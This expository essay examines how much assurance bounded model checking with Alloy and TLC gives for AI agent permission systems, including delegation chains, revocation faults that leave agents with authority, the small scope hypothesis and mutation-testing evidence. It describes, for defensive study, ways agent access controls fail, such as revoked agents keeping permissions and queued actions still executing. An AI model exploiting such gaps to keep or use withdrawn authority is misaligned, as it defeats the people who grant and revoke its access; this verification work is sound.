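# How much assurance bounded exhaustive checking gives for AI agent permission systems

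## What a bounded check of an agent permission system shows

Bounded exhaustive checking finds faults in the design of a computer system. An engineer writes a precise description of the design, fixes a small size such as three agents and twelve steps, and runs a program that examines every behavior the description permits at that size. The program either finds a behavior that breaks a stated rule or shows that none exists up to that size. In 2026 several research groups used the method on the rules that govern what AI agents may do. A deployed system can have many more agents, longer chains of delegated authority and more requests for human approval than the checked description, so it matters how much assurance a finding of "no violation" at a small size gives about a larger one.

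An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or an email client. Its permission system is the set of rules and software that determine which actions the agent may take, on whose behalf, and who may grant or withdraw that right. An agent picks its own path to a goal, whereas ordinary software follows paths that a programmer wrote in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission for one path to a goal need not cover another.

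A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold a permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges principals in five layers: the human user, the organization that runs the agent, an orchestrating agent that plans the work, the sub-agents it calls, and the tools. The paper places the permission decision at the tool call, when the system has to establish whose authority the agent is using and whether that authority covers the action.

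### One person, two permissions

Suppose a person asks agent A to write a report from a folder of records and email it to a client. The person grants A two permissions, "read" and "send". A may pass either one to other agents, for instance "read" to an agent B that checks the figures. These grants form a delegation chain, which starts with a person and continues as each holder passes authority to the next. Under a rule called attenuation, a holder may pass on at most the authority it received, so an agent with only "read" cannot give anyone "send". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a sub-agent gets only the resources its sub-task requires, even if the agent above it holds more.

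Revocation withdraws a grant, perhaps because the job is over or the person has stopped trusting A. Approval is finer-grained. The user or a designated reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation, for example by clicking to let the finished report leave the company. Approvals can become outdated. Zhou and Zhang note that in a similar report-writing workflow, a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already waiting in a queue.

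### The model and its states

To check such a system, an engineer first writes a model, which is a simplified formal description of the system's states and permitted steps. This formal model usually omits the language model inside an agent. In the running example, a state is the record of all grants in force. Two kinds of step change this record. A principal can grant an agent a permission that the principal has, or withdraw a grant it made earlier.

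The model lets any agent take any permitted step at any time. A check can therefore account for the unpredictability of agents, because the behaviors checked include those of an agent that has been tricked by a malicious instruction.

A property is a statement that must hold in every reachable state of the model. In the running example, the property is that every agent that can use a permission is at the end of an unbroken chain of current grants of that permission, starting with the person. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revocation in agent workflows, uses essentially the same condition. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path of unrevoked grants connects it to a trusted root, so an agent authorized by two others can lose one of them and keep its authority. *VERA* treats an agent keeping authority it should have lost as a security failure, and an agent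 losing authority it should have kept as a failure of availability and correctness. The running example's property rules out only the security failure.

The scope of a check is the set of limits within which it is exhaustive, such as the numbers of agents, permissions, messages and steps. Scopes stay small because of simple arithmetic. For a given permission, each agent either has or has not granted it to each other agent. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) such ordered pairs, so with *p* permissions the record of grants between agents has *p*·*n*(*n* − 1) yes-or-no entries, and the number of possible records is 2^(*p*·*n*(*n* − 1)). With two permissions:

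| Agents | Yes-or-no entries | Possible records | Time to list them at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 | 4 microseconds |
| 5 | 40 | about 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 180 | about 10^54 | about 5 × 10^37 years |

The person's own grants raise the exponent to *p*·*n*², which makes 262,144 records for three agents. If each approval request can be absent, waiting, approved or refused, ten possible requests multiply the count by about a million. Some of this is repetition, because swapping the names of two agents with the same role changes nothing of interest. But ten agents have only about 3.6 million orderings, and dividing by that number still leaves more than 10^47 records.

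### How Alloy and TLC search

Alloy is a language for describing structures, with an analyzer that looks for structures that violate a given property. Daniel Jackson, who led the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that built it, described the approach in the article *Alloy* (2019) as "running all small tests". The user sets a scope, which caps the number of elements of each type. The caps can differ, so a check might allow five agents but only two permissions. A counterexample is a behavior that violates the property or, for a static design, a structure that does. According to Alloy's official tutorial page, *Syntax for check statements*, the analyzer is certain to find a counterexample if one exists within those caps.

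The analyzer translates the question of whether the model permits anything that violates the property into a formula over yes-or-no variables. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. In Jackson's illustration, a design with five relations over five elements has about 10^37 states, but the solver can usually find the answer by examining a tiny part of them. For the grants between three agents in the running example, one state takes 12 variables. A trace of twelve steps passes through thirteen states, so it takes at least 156 variables, or at least 2,340 with ten agents. The number of variables grows far more slowly than the number of states, which is why a solver can sometimes check a model that has too many states to check one at a time.

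Even so, Alloy users usually keep scopes low. In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a thread on Alloy's user forum, a newcomer asks about a paper that recommended three to five elements per type. The reply confirms that this is typical and adds that behavior over time often needs a larger bound, so Alloy 6 sets the default trace length to ten.

TLC checks models written in TLA+, a language in which an engineer writes the initial states and the permitted steps as mathematical formulas, often without fixing the number of components. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how the user first makes the model finite, for example by naming three processors and capping each message queue at three messages. TLC then puts the initial states in a queue. It takes a state from the front, generates every state that one permitted step can produce, and ignores any it has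 already generated. It tests each new state against the property and adds those that pass to the back of the queue. If a state fails, TLC prints the path that led to it. No shorter path leads to a failure, because TLC checks all states closer to the start first, though the 1999 version guaranteed this only when running on a single thread. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of agent protocols, uses such paths as evidence of a weakness and as input for a test of the real software.

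TLC's search is exhaustive except for a small chance of skipping states. To save memory, TLC stores only a 64-bit checksum of each state it has found, and if two different states share a checksum, it discards the later one unexamined. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, give about 900 million states as the largest space TLC had covered by 2002. If checksums behave like random numbers, the chance of at least one clash in a space of that size is about 2 percent, and at a few million states it is negligible.

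### A fault that two agents expose

The simplest way to program revocation is to delete the grant that the person names and nothing else. Suppose also that a tool call succeeds whenever the record contains any grant of the permission to the caller. A check of this design soon returns a counterexample:

1. The person grants "send" to A.
2. A grants "send" to B.
3. The person revokes the grant to A.

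The record now contains a single grant, from A to B. B can still send email, and no chain connects B to the person.

A check with two agents, one permission and three steps is enough to find the violation. At that size, the record has four possible entries (person to A, person to B, A to B, B to A), so it has 16 possible states. All 16 are reachable under the single-deletion rule, and three of them violate the property. TLC would find no violation in the starting state, the two states one step away or the three states two steps away, but would find one at the third step. A check with only one agent would find no violation, however many steps it covered.

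An obvious repair is to let revocation cascade. After deleting the named grant, the system also deletes every grant whose giver no longer receives the permission from anyone, and repeats this until nothing changes. The repaired model has no violations with up to two agents and three steps, but a fourth step allows one. The person grants "send" to A, A grants it to B, B grants it back to A, and the person revokes the grant to A. A still receives the permission from B, and B from A, so the cascade deletes nothing further and both keep their access.

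Liu and colleagues exclude such loops by requiring the graph of grants to have no cycles. Another remedy, a path rule, has neither fault. At each revocation, it deletes every grant whose giver the person can no longer reach through a chain of current grants.

Faults similar to the single-deletion fault occur in real standards. OAuth is a widely used family of protocols in which software proves its permissions with tokens. One of its standards, *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), lets a service trade one token for another, much as A passes authority to B. The exchange does not tightly link the two tokens, and whether revoking the old one affects the new one depends on the implementation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, found a similar gap by running TLC on a model of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting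 agents to tools. In their counterexample, a session's credential remains valid after the session closes, even with no attacker involved. The protocol's specification recommends limits on how long tokens last but does not specify revocation, so the researchers class the finding as a gap in its recommendations rather than a breach of the standard.

### Sampling and proof

Random testing also tries many behaviors, but it picks them by chance. A million random grant records for ten agents would cover less than one part in 10^48 of the possibilities, and a fault that depends on a rare combination may never come up. However, random testing can be used on systems too large to check exhaustively. Lamport and colleagues used it on a protocol for computers built on Intel's Itanium processor. The design seemed to need at least four processors before anything interesting happened, and TLC could not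 exhaustively check instances large enough to give them confidence. They had TLC generate random runs of large instances and considered those tests meaningful.

A proof covers systems of every size, and the proof for the path rule is short. The property holds at the start because there are no grants. A grant step preserves it because the giver already has a chain from the person, and the receiver's chain is one link longer. A revoke step preserves it because it removes every grant whose giver has lost its chain, and those grants are not part of any other agent's chain. This reasoning doesn't depend on the number of agents or steps.

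Most designs are harder to prove correct. Jackson wrote in 2019 that proofs often take orders of magnitude more effort than the design itself, and that a failed attempt at a proof does not show that the property is false. *Tether* (2026), a system for enforcing policies on agents, uses a language model to do much of this work. The model looks for either a counterexample or a proof that an agent policy never reaches a forbidden state in a trace of any length. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

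A bounded check that passes resembles a proof within its scope and has no direct bearing on anything outside it. A violation applies more widely. In the running example, a violation with two agents is also a violation with two thousand, since the other 1,998 can stand idle. Zheng and colleagues rely on this when they call TLC a "bounded counterexample generator" and argue that they don't need larger settings to exhibit the failures they found. Their argument is sound for those failures but does not extend to the checks that passed.

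### From a clean result to a deployed system

Someone who relies on a clean result when deploying a permission system is making an argument with four premises:

1. The model has no violation of the property within the scope.
2. If the model had a violation at any size, it would have one within the scope.
3. The deployed system behaves like the model.
4. The property captures what must not happen.

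Therefore the deployed system does not do what must not happen.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one premise. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the model has no violation at any size, including the size of the deployment. Premise 3 extends this result to the running software. Premise 4 links the formal property to the harm people care about, so if there is no formal violation, that harm doesn't occur either.

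The tool establishes Premise 1, and there is little to dispute apart from bugs in the tool or a checksum collision. But the premise can be true merely because the model has no behaviors, since such a model passes every check. This can happen in Alloy because each constraint an engineer adds removes behaviors, and two constraints that contradict each other remove all of them. Engineers can catch the problem by asking the analyzer for examples of normal operation as well as for violations. Jackson recommends this habit because the examples also expose misunderstandings about the design.

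Premise 3 is usually called conformance, meaning that what the running software does agrees with what the model allows. For a property of this kind, only one direction matters: everything the software does must be possible in the model. Zheng and colleagues found a clear failure of conformance. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to sanitize the output of tools, and a model that assumed servers meet this requirement would contain only sanitized output. They sent five malicious texts through the protocol's software kit, and all five came out unchanged.

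The property can also be too weak. Jackson writes that the value of checking a property is "always contingent on the sufficiency of the property itself". The property in the running example holds in a system that never grants anything to anyone. It also holds if B queues an email, then loses its permission, and the email still goes out an hour later, because the property covers who has access, not what happens to earlier requests. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) focuses on such cases. In one, the operator receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a remote queue that has already accepted the work can still carry it out.

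The main question is whether premise 2 holds. A run of the tool establishes premise 1, and engineers can work on premises 3 and 4 by testing the software and thinking more carefully about what they want to forbid. No single run can establish premise 2, because even a larger scope leaves still larger systems unchecked. For example, a revocation routine that follows a delegation chain for a hundred links and then stops would pass every check with fewer than a hundred agents.

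Claims based on bounded checks often leave unstated the assumption that longer traces would also be safe. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) modeled a calendar agent in Alloy with tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. The analyzer explored every trace up to a bound. Without safety policies, it quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the policies in force, it found none. They concluded that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", without mentioning the bound. That may well be true of such a small system, but the search alone does not establish it for longer traces.

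For some kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that checking a particular small size settles the result for every larger size, so premise 2 is a theorem for them. For other kinds, premise 2 rests on the small scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most faults appear in some small instance. That hypothesis is about most faults across many designs, whereas premise 2 is about any faults that remain in one design after those that appear in small instances have been removed.

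## The small scope hypothesis and the experiments that tested it

Daniel Jackson named the small scope hypothesis and designed Alloy's analysis around it. In *Alloy*, he states it as "most bugs can be demonstrated with small counterexamples". His book *Software Abstractions* explains that a flaw in a model usually comes from mishandling a particular arrangement of elements, or shape, and that a shape that causes trouble in a large instance usually occurs in small ones too.

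The loop that defeats cascading revocation has a small shape, since two agents are enough to form it. The reasoning does not apply to faults with large shapes, such as the one in the revocation routine that stops after a hundred links. Researchers have studied how often faults have large shapes mostly by inserting faults into working programs and counting how many a small scope catches.

### Most faults, most systems, this system

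People use the hypothesis to support three different claims:

- Most faults have a small counterexample.
- Most faulty systems have a small counterexample.
- This particular system has a small counterexample if it is faulty.

Jackson's wording is about faults. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* also refers to faults, stating that "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked", so what counts as small depends on how much a computer can handle. The reply in the forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?* is about models, and says that in many of them, a property that can fail at all can fail within a small scope. The newcomer in the same thread quotes a stronger statement, that if three to five elements per type yield no counterexample to a claim, a counterexample of any size is "highly unlikely (but not impossible)". Premise 2 is the corresponding claim about this particular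 system.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the claims differ. Suppose engineers write 1,000 designs with ten faults each, and every fault independently has a 95 percent chance of having a small counterexample. Then most faults have a small counterexample, and practically every design contains at least one fault that does. The engineers check all the designs and repair every fault they find, without adding new ones. About 400 designs still contain a fault, since 1 − 0.95^10 is about 0.40, and no further check at that scope can reveal it. If each design had started with one fault, only about 50 would still be faulty. A catch rate is therefore little use for judging a repaired design without some idea of how many faults it began with.

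The experiments measure what fraction of faults are caught, so they give direct evidence about the claim that most faults have a small counterexample, but only indirect evidence about premise 2.

### Inserted faults in data structures

In the most detailed of these experiments, *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (MIT, 2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested ten Java programs that store and retrieve data, such as search trees, heaps and hash sets. The programmer supplies a function that returns "true" for a valid structure, and their tool, Korat, searches for and generates every structure up to a given scope that passes.

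Most candidates are invalid. For a search tree with at most three nodes, there are 1,769,472 ways to fill in the fields, and only 15 of them give distinct valid trees. Korat avoids trying them all by recording which fields the validity function reads before it rejects a candidate. If the function rejects a tree because both links from the root lead to the same node, the unread fields make no difference, so Korat skips all 27,648 candidates that share the defect. It also generates only one of any group of trees that differ only in which node object is in which position.

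To measure the quality of these inputs, the researchers made between 205 and 297 mutants of each program, about 2,600 in all. A mutant is a copy of a program with one deliberate fault, in this case a replaced operator (such as "<" changed to "<="), variable or method call. The researchers ran each original program and its mutants on every input within the scope. An input catches a mutant if the mutant gives a different output from the original, produces an invalid structure, or runs out of time or memory.

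The percentage of mutants caught rose with scope as follows. A dash marks a scope beyond the largest one reported.

| Data structure | Scope 3 | Scope 4 | Scope 5 | Scope 6 | Scope 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Search tree | 79.8 | 92.6 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Sorted list | 90.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Binomial heap | 89.7 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 96.9 |
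| Array heap | 69.7 | 86.1 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Disjoint sets | 88.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | – | – |
| Network name tree | 75.1 | 91.2 | 93.7 | – | – |
| Hash set | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Tree map | 61.1 | 78.2 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Fibonacci heap | 75.1 | 81.5 | 88.9 | – | – |

These rates are high for such small inputs and are the best-known support for the hypothesis. The scope needed varies, though. The linked list reached its maximum at three elements and the search tree at six.

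In the search tree, inputs of scope five executed every line and every branch of the code, but two more mutants were detected at scope six. Marinov and colleagues explain the gap with a mutant of the routine that removes an element. A loop in the original moves one node further down the tree on each pass, but in the mutant it returns to the same node on every pass after the first. Trees with up to four nodes execute every line of the routine but never make the loop run more than once. The smallest tree that exposes the fault has five nodes and makes the mutant loop forever. A revocation routine that follows a delegation chain could contain the same mistake, and a test report showing that every line had run would not reveal it.

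For five of the ten structures, the catch rate was still rising at the largest scope. The hash set is the most difficult case, because each increase in scope from three to seven caught one more of the 244 mutants, which gives no indication of where the increases would stop.

The researchers also compared all the inputs within one scope against a random sample of the same size from the next scope up. The exhaustive set caught more mutants in five structures, the same number in three, and fewer in two, the Fibonacci heap and the network name tree. Catch rates for those two structures were also climbing fastest at the end, which suggests that random testing at larger scopes is worth adding when an exhaustive check has to stop while it is still finding new faults.

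### Why a level catch rate is hard to read

When small inputs catch 90 percent of mutants, some of the remaining 10 percent may not be faults. Some mutants are equivalent to the original program, meaning that they behave the same on every input. For example, changing "<" to "<=" has no effect if the two numbers are never equal. No test can catch an equivalent mutant, and no general method can identify them all.

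When the catch rate stops rising, the uncaught mutants may all be equivalent, or some may have faults that only larger inputs reveal. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the Fibonacci heap's uncaught mutants and found that every one they inspected was equivalent. The tree map's code was too complicated to judge by reading, so they ran its uncaught mutants at scope eight, and all survived. That raised their confidence that these mutants were equivalent, but the inference relies on part of what the experiment was meant to test, that a mutant with no visible fault at small sizes is probably correct at larger ones.

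A second mutation experiment shows how misleading a level stretch can be. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, applied the MIT method to answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. They took 20 programs from a solver competition and generated up to 300 mutants of each, using 20 kinds of small change, such as deleting a rule, dropping a condition or swapping two terms. They measured scope by the number of different constants in the input, where a constant is a name for one particular thing. Seven of their programs gave these results, up to the largest scope reported for each:

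| Program | Share of mutants caught at each scope |
|---|---|
| Reachability | 25% at 1, 96% at 2, 100% at 3 |
| Graph coloring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Grammar-based information extraction | 1% at 10, 26% at 11, 47% at 12, 75% at 13 |
| Sokoban | 60% at 4, 60% at 5, 84% at 6, 84% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Hydraulic leaking | 65% at 4, 65% at 5, 78% at 6, 78% at 7, 83% at 8 |
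| Number link | 36% at 4, 36% at 5, 63% at 6, 63% at 7, 67% at 8 |

In Labyrinth, adding one constant to scope seven raised the share of faults caught from 7 to 94 percent. Scope seven already allowed at least 8.7 trillion inputs, and testing all of them would have missed nearly all the faults, so the number of inputs would not have shown that the scope was too small.

Sokoban and the hydraulic program have false plateaus, where the share of mutants caught stops rising and then rises again at a larger scope. The hydraulic program's first plateau is easy to explain, because scopes four and five both allow twelve inputs. But scope seven allows 2,096 inputs, up from 816 at scope six, and still caught no larger share of mutants, while scope eight caught more. An engineer who stopped as soon as a larger scope found nothing new would have stopped too early on both programs.

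Oetsch and colleagues used a more careful version of that stopping rule. When the rate leveled off, they examined all or a random sample of the remaining mutants by hand to check whether they were equivalent. On this basis they concluded that a small scope is enough to catch all the faulty mutants. The published rates alone don't establish this. The rate reached 100 percent for two of the 20 programs and leveled off for one, but it was still rising for the other 17 at the largest scope reported. In Number link, for example, they count the uncaught third of the mutants as equivalent, though the last increase in scope raised the rate from 63 to 67 percent.

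They may still be right about most of the uncaught mutants. The competition programs contained many redundant rules, and deleting one of two rules that forbid the same thing changes nothing. But the conclusion depends more on the inspections than on the figures.

In both experiments, the researchers compared each mutant with a correct program, so any difference in output exposed the fault. The designer of a new permission system has no correct version to compare with and must rely on a test oracle, some other means of judging whether an output is right. In results published in 2025 for answer-set programs with actual test oracles, testing within small scopes still found a high proportion of errors. However, the proportion depended on the program, and reliable scores required a suitable oracle.

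In a bounded check of a permission system, the property is the oracle. If a mutant takes a permission away from an agent that should keep it, a comparison with the correct system would catch the mutant, but the running example's property would not. A check that relies on one or two properties is therefore likely to catch a smaller share of faults than the catch rates from mutation experiments suggest.

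### A rule of thumb for choosing the scope

Oetsch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given scope is sufficient, so they offer an estimate: the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. Every program they tested needed a scope larger than this estimate, but by at most a few constants. The estimate makes sense if faults sit in individual rules, since an input then needs enough different constants to fill every variable in the faulty rule, plus a few more to make the consequences visible.

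A basic delegation policy for one permission takes two lines in this kind of language:

```
holds(X) :- grant(person, X).
holds(Y) :- holds(X), grant(X, Y).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and capital letters are variables. An agent holds the permission if the person granted it to that agent, or if another holder did. To revoke a grant, the system deletes it from the input and the solver recomputes the holders. This has the same effect as the path rule described earlier.

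The policy contains one constant, "person", and the second rule has two variables. The sum is three, which stands for the person and two agents, but the scope should be somewhat larger because a scope of three can miss a fault. For example, a mutant of the policy might have "grant(person, X)" in place of "holds(X)" in the second rule, so that authority travels at most two links from the person. With two agents and no grants to the person, every agent that can receive the permission does so within two links, so the mutant and the original agree on every input. With a third agent, the person can grant the permission to A, A to B, and B to C, and C then holds it under the original policy but not under the mutant.

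Adding "a few" constants to the sum gives four to six, meaning the person and three to five agents. That is a sensible starting point for this policy and for faults like the inserted ones. Approvals, expiry dates and several permissions would each add constants or variables and raise the estimate.

The estimate fails badly if a rule keeps a count. Suppose the second rule also tracked the number of links so far and allowed no more than 100. The program would then have three constants (person, 1 and 100) and at most three variables in a rule, which add up to six. But the first agent it wrongly refused would be the 101st in a chain.

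### Real faults

Inserted faults are convenient because researchers know how many there are, whereas they usually know only about the real faults that somebody has found. Jackson's support for the hypothesis in *Alloy* has this limitation. In many case studies, researchers ran the analysis at several scopes and showed afterwards that a small one would have been enough for "all the bugs discovered". Those bugs would not include any that needed a larger scope than the ones tried.

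In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (2004), Sullivan, Yang and colleagues looked for unknown faults in Galileo, a program that NASA was already using to estimate the reliability of complex equipment. Galileo's input is a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. The researchers ran the program on every tree with up to four events and every five-event tree without special constraints, about 250,000 inputs in total. They compared its answers with those of a slower program written to be easy to verify.

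The tests revealed eight faults in Galileo, three in the formal specification, and three in the slower program. One fault in Galileo arose when a component with two spares also had a dependency that made one spare fail along with it. The engineers had missed it partly because users rarely combined those features and partly because the wrong answer looked plausible. Permission systems have similar combinations that fit into small instances, such as a delegated permission that also needs approval.

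At least one fault depended on a numerical value rather than on size. It appeared in a tree with only two events, but only when a component's failure rate was high. A scope that limits the number of components does not determine which numerical values to try. The generator handled numbers poorly, and the researchers had to fill in selected values afterwards. In a permission system, the corresponding values would include expiry times and spending limits.

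The tests stopped at five events because testing all of the roughly 93 million trees with six events, at two minutes each, would have taken 355 years. In the 2005 journal version, *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues explain that they had aimed for six events because a tree they already knew to be ambiguous had six. The 2004 tests therefore did not cover at least one known ambiguous tree. Coppit and colleagues describe the outcome as "a limited positive finding, based on one experiment". The share of faults that the tests caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many remained in Galileo. Sullivan and colleagues also warn that covering all small inputs supports no conclusion about a system's statistical reliability.

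In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured the share of real faults that bounded checks caught. They reintroduced 89 publicly reported memory-safety defects into the code of four operating systems for embedded devices. Such a defect lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. They looked for the defects with unit proofs, which are bounded checks of one function and the functions it calls. An engineer describes the inputs the function can receive and limits how often each loop may run, and a tool examines every execution within those limits.

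The people who wrote the proofs knew that each function had a defect but not what it was. They started every loop limit at one and raised it only if the check failed to reach some of the code. Their proofs caught 66 of the 89 defects, or 74 percent, and exposed 19 previously unreported defects.

The researchers then studied the defects they had missed and adjusted the proofs, which exposed eight more. Five of these needed a higher limit on loops or string length, including one that needed 32-character strings when the default maximum was 20. The other three needed a source file that the original proof had left out. The tool ran out of memory on ten of the 15 defects that no adjustment exposed.

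Only five of the 74 defects that the tool eventually caught needed larger bounds, which is good evidence that most faults of this type are small. For an engineer checking new code, though, 74 percent is the more realistic figure, because the researchers knew what they were looking for when they made the adjustments. Most of the misses came from code outside the check or from the tool running out of memory, not from loop or string limits, and a larger scope would have made the memory problem worse.

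In the study, 58 of the 92 loops that needed a limit of their own needed only two or three passes. Loops over linked lists and over data of variable length never needed more than three. Loops that processed strings, or that ran a fixed number of times, needed up to 65, because the code contained a larger number, such as the length of a buffer. Similarly, if a permission system has a maximum chain length or a cap on waiting approvals, the check has to go past that number, or the engineer has to make the number smaller in the model.

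The developers of Bosque, a programming language, use a bound in this range. Their checker examines all lists of up to three elements, and they propose using it to validate the behavior of AI agents. They justify the limit by citing the small scope hypothesis rather than by measuring how many faults longer lists would expose.

### Inserted faults and design errors

None of these experiments measured a catch rate for permission systems. Applying their results to such systems requires assuming that the faults in the experiments resemble the mistakes people make when designing rules about authority. Mutation testing makes a similar assumption, and the standard argument for it is the coupling effect, the idea that tests that catch simple faults often catch complicated ones too.

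Some design errors in permission systems resemble mutants. Revocation that deletes only the named grant lacks a rule for the grants that depend on it, and deleting a rule is one of the changes that Oetsch and colleagues made. A system that doesn't check whether an approval is still current lacks a condition, and deleting a condition is another of their changes. For mistakes like these, the mutation results are a reasonable guide.

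Other errors are conceptual. Cascading revocation works as its designer intended, but the designer chose to check for any remaining grant instead of a chain back to the person. Jackson's main example in *Alloy* also contains a conceptual error. In that design, web browsers label each request with its origin so that a server can reject requests that a malicious page makes in the user's name. There are separate rules for ordinary responses, redirected requests and requests embedded in a page. The design looks plausible, but the analyzer can find a flaw in it. Jackson simplified it from a real model that had exposed several serious flaws in browser security. Conceptual errors can therefore have small counterexamples too, although these are again examples that somebody found.

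A representative collection of faulty designs would test the small scope hypothesis better than more individual examples would, but such collections are hard to find. *FLACK* (2021), a study of how to locate faults in Alloy models, drew its main benchmark from graduate students' homework and warned that these small models may not represent real ones. It also tried its method on a few larger models, including one of Android's permissions. Failures in deployed distributed systems provide more real mistakes, but few of them concern permissions.

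The mutation experiments also left out the faults that would most damage premise 2. The researchers inserted changes that swap one variable for another, remove a condition or alter a number by one. None of these changes cuts a program off after a hundred steps or makes it discard the oldest revocation once a list is full, so a catch rate of 95 percent does not cover faults of that kind.

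## Bug depth: how many threads, machines and steps real failures need

Failures in deployed software, where the faults occurred naturally, are a second source of evidence about premise 2. Several research groups have collected such failures and worked out the minimum each one needs to occur. They measured different things, such as the number of threads, machines or inputs involved. A scope such as three agents and twelve steps limits only some of these, so a failure can be small by one measure and still fall outside the scope.

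Much of this work is about concurrency bugs. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others, and a schedule is the order in which the steps of all the threads run. A concurrency bug causes a failure under some schedules but not others.

### Three races between an email and a revocation

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) defines the depth of a concurrency bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it. An ordering constraint requires a particular step of one thread to happen before a particular step of another. Any schedule that meets these constraints triggers the bug, whatever the order of the remaining steps.

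Suppose agent B in the running example holds "send". One thread sends B's emails, and another handles the person's revocations. The rule is that no email goes out after a revocation has deleted B's grant. Three designs break this rule at three different depths:

| Email thread | Revocation thread | Order that breaks the rule | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Delete the grant | Delete, send | 1 |
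| Check the permission, send | Delete the grant | Check, delete, send | 2 |
| Check the permission, send | Delete the grant, close B's mail connection | Check, delete, send, close | 3 |

Without a permission check, the email breaks the rule whenever the deletion comes before it, which is one constraint. With a check, the failure also requires the check to come before the deletion, because a later check would have shown that the permission was gone. Closing the connection adds a third constraint, because the email must also leave before the connection closes.

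The steps can occur in two orders in the design without a check, three in the design with a check, and six in the design that also closes the connection. Exactly one order breaks the rule in each design. The extra safeguard makes the failure rarer and harder to find, but doesn't remove it. A second check just before sending wouldn't raise the depth, because the deletion could still happen between that check and the email.

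All three races involve two threads, so depth is not the number of threads. However, a deadlock in which *n* threads wait for each other in a ring does have depth *n*. Agents that each wait for the next one's approval could form such a ring. If the rules allow rings of any length, two agents are enough to expose the problem, but if the designers have forbidden pairs of agents from approving each other and overlooked longer rings, the smallest deadlock needs three.

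Depth also differs from the number of preemptions, which are the times the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. In an example from Burckhardt and colleagues, one thread announces that an object is ready before creating it, while another thread waits for the announcement and then uses the object. The bug has depth one because it only requires the use to come before the creation. But it also needs a preemption, because the scheduler must interrupt the first thread between the announcement and the creation.

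For a bounded check, the most important distinction is between a bug's depth and the number of steps needed to reach it. A race of depth one can happen after ten steps or after ten million. Searching at depth one, the researchers found a previously unknown bug in the Firefox web browser, which performed about 38 million synchronization operations, the steps by which threads communicate. A check that stops at twelve steps covers races of any depth that can occur within twelve steps, but none that need more.

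### A scheduler that looks for shallow bugs

The definition allowed Burckhardt and colleagues to build a scheduler with a known minimum chance of finding a bug of a given depth *d*. For a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps in total, it works as follows:

1. Give each thread a different random priority.
2. Pick *d* − 1 random points among the *k* steps.
3. At every step, run the thread with the highest priority, skipping any that are waiting for something. On reaching one of the chosen points, drop the running thread's priority below all the initial ones.

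If the test's inputs can trigger a bug of depth *d*, a single run finds it with probability at least 1/(*n*·*k*^(*d*−1)). At depth one, one thread has to be late, and it is certain to be late enough if it has the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Each further constraint requires some thread to pause at one particular step, and a random point falls on that step with probability 1/*k*. The choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

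With five agents as the threads and 100 steps in total, the chance that a run finds a bug is at least 1 in 5 at depth one, 1 in 500 at depth two and 1 in 50,000 at depth three. A depth-two bug that the tested inputs can trigger therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of going undetected in about 1,500 runs. The same confidence at depth three takes about 150,000 runs.

Trying every schedule is infeasible even at this size. If each of the five agents takes 20 steps, there are 100!/(20!)^5 schedules, or about 10^66. TLC does far less work than that because many schedules lead to the same states, and it examines each state once. An exhaustive check that finishes is also certain to cover bugs of every depth within its scope. The random scheduler doesn't provide that certainty, but it can run on systems far too large to search exhaustively.

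But its guarantee weakens as systems grow. With 1,000 agents and 10,000 steps, it falls to 1 in 1,000 at depth one and 1 in 10 million at depth two. Bindal, Bansal and Lal object that even a search restricted by depth may be too large for most programs.

The actual chance of finding a bug is often much higher than the guaranteed minimum, because a program may have several ways to trigger the same bug. For a depth-two bug in Dryad, a system for processing data in parallel, the guaranteed chance was 2 in 100,000, but the scheduler triggered the bug in 16 percent of a million runs. Stress testing, or running the program repeatedly under heavy load, never triggered it in a million runs. In a program that shares out work from a queue, the chance of finding a bug rose as the number of threads increased from two to 65, because each new thread could collide with the queue's owner in the same way.

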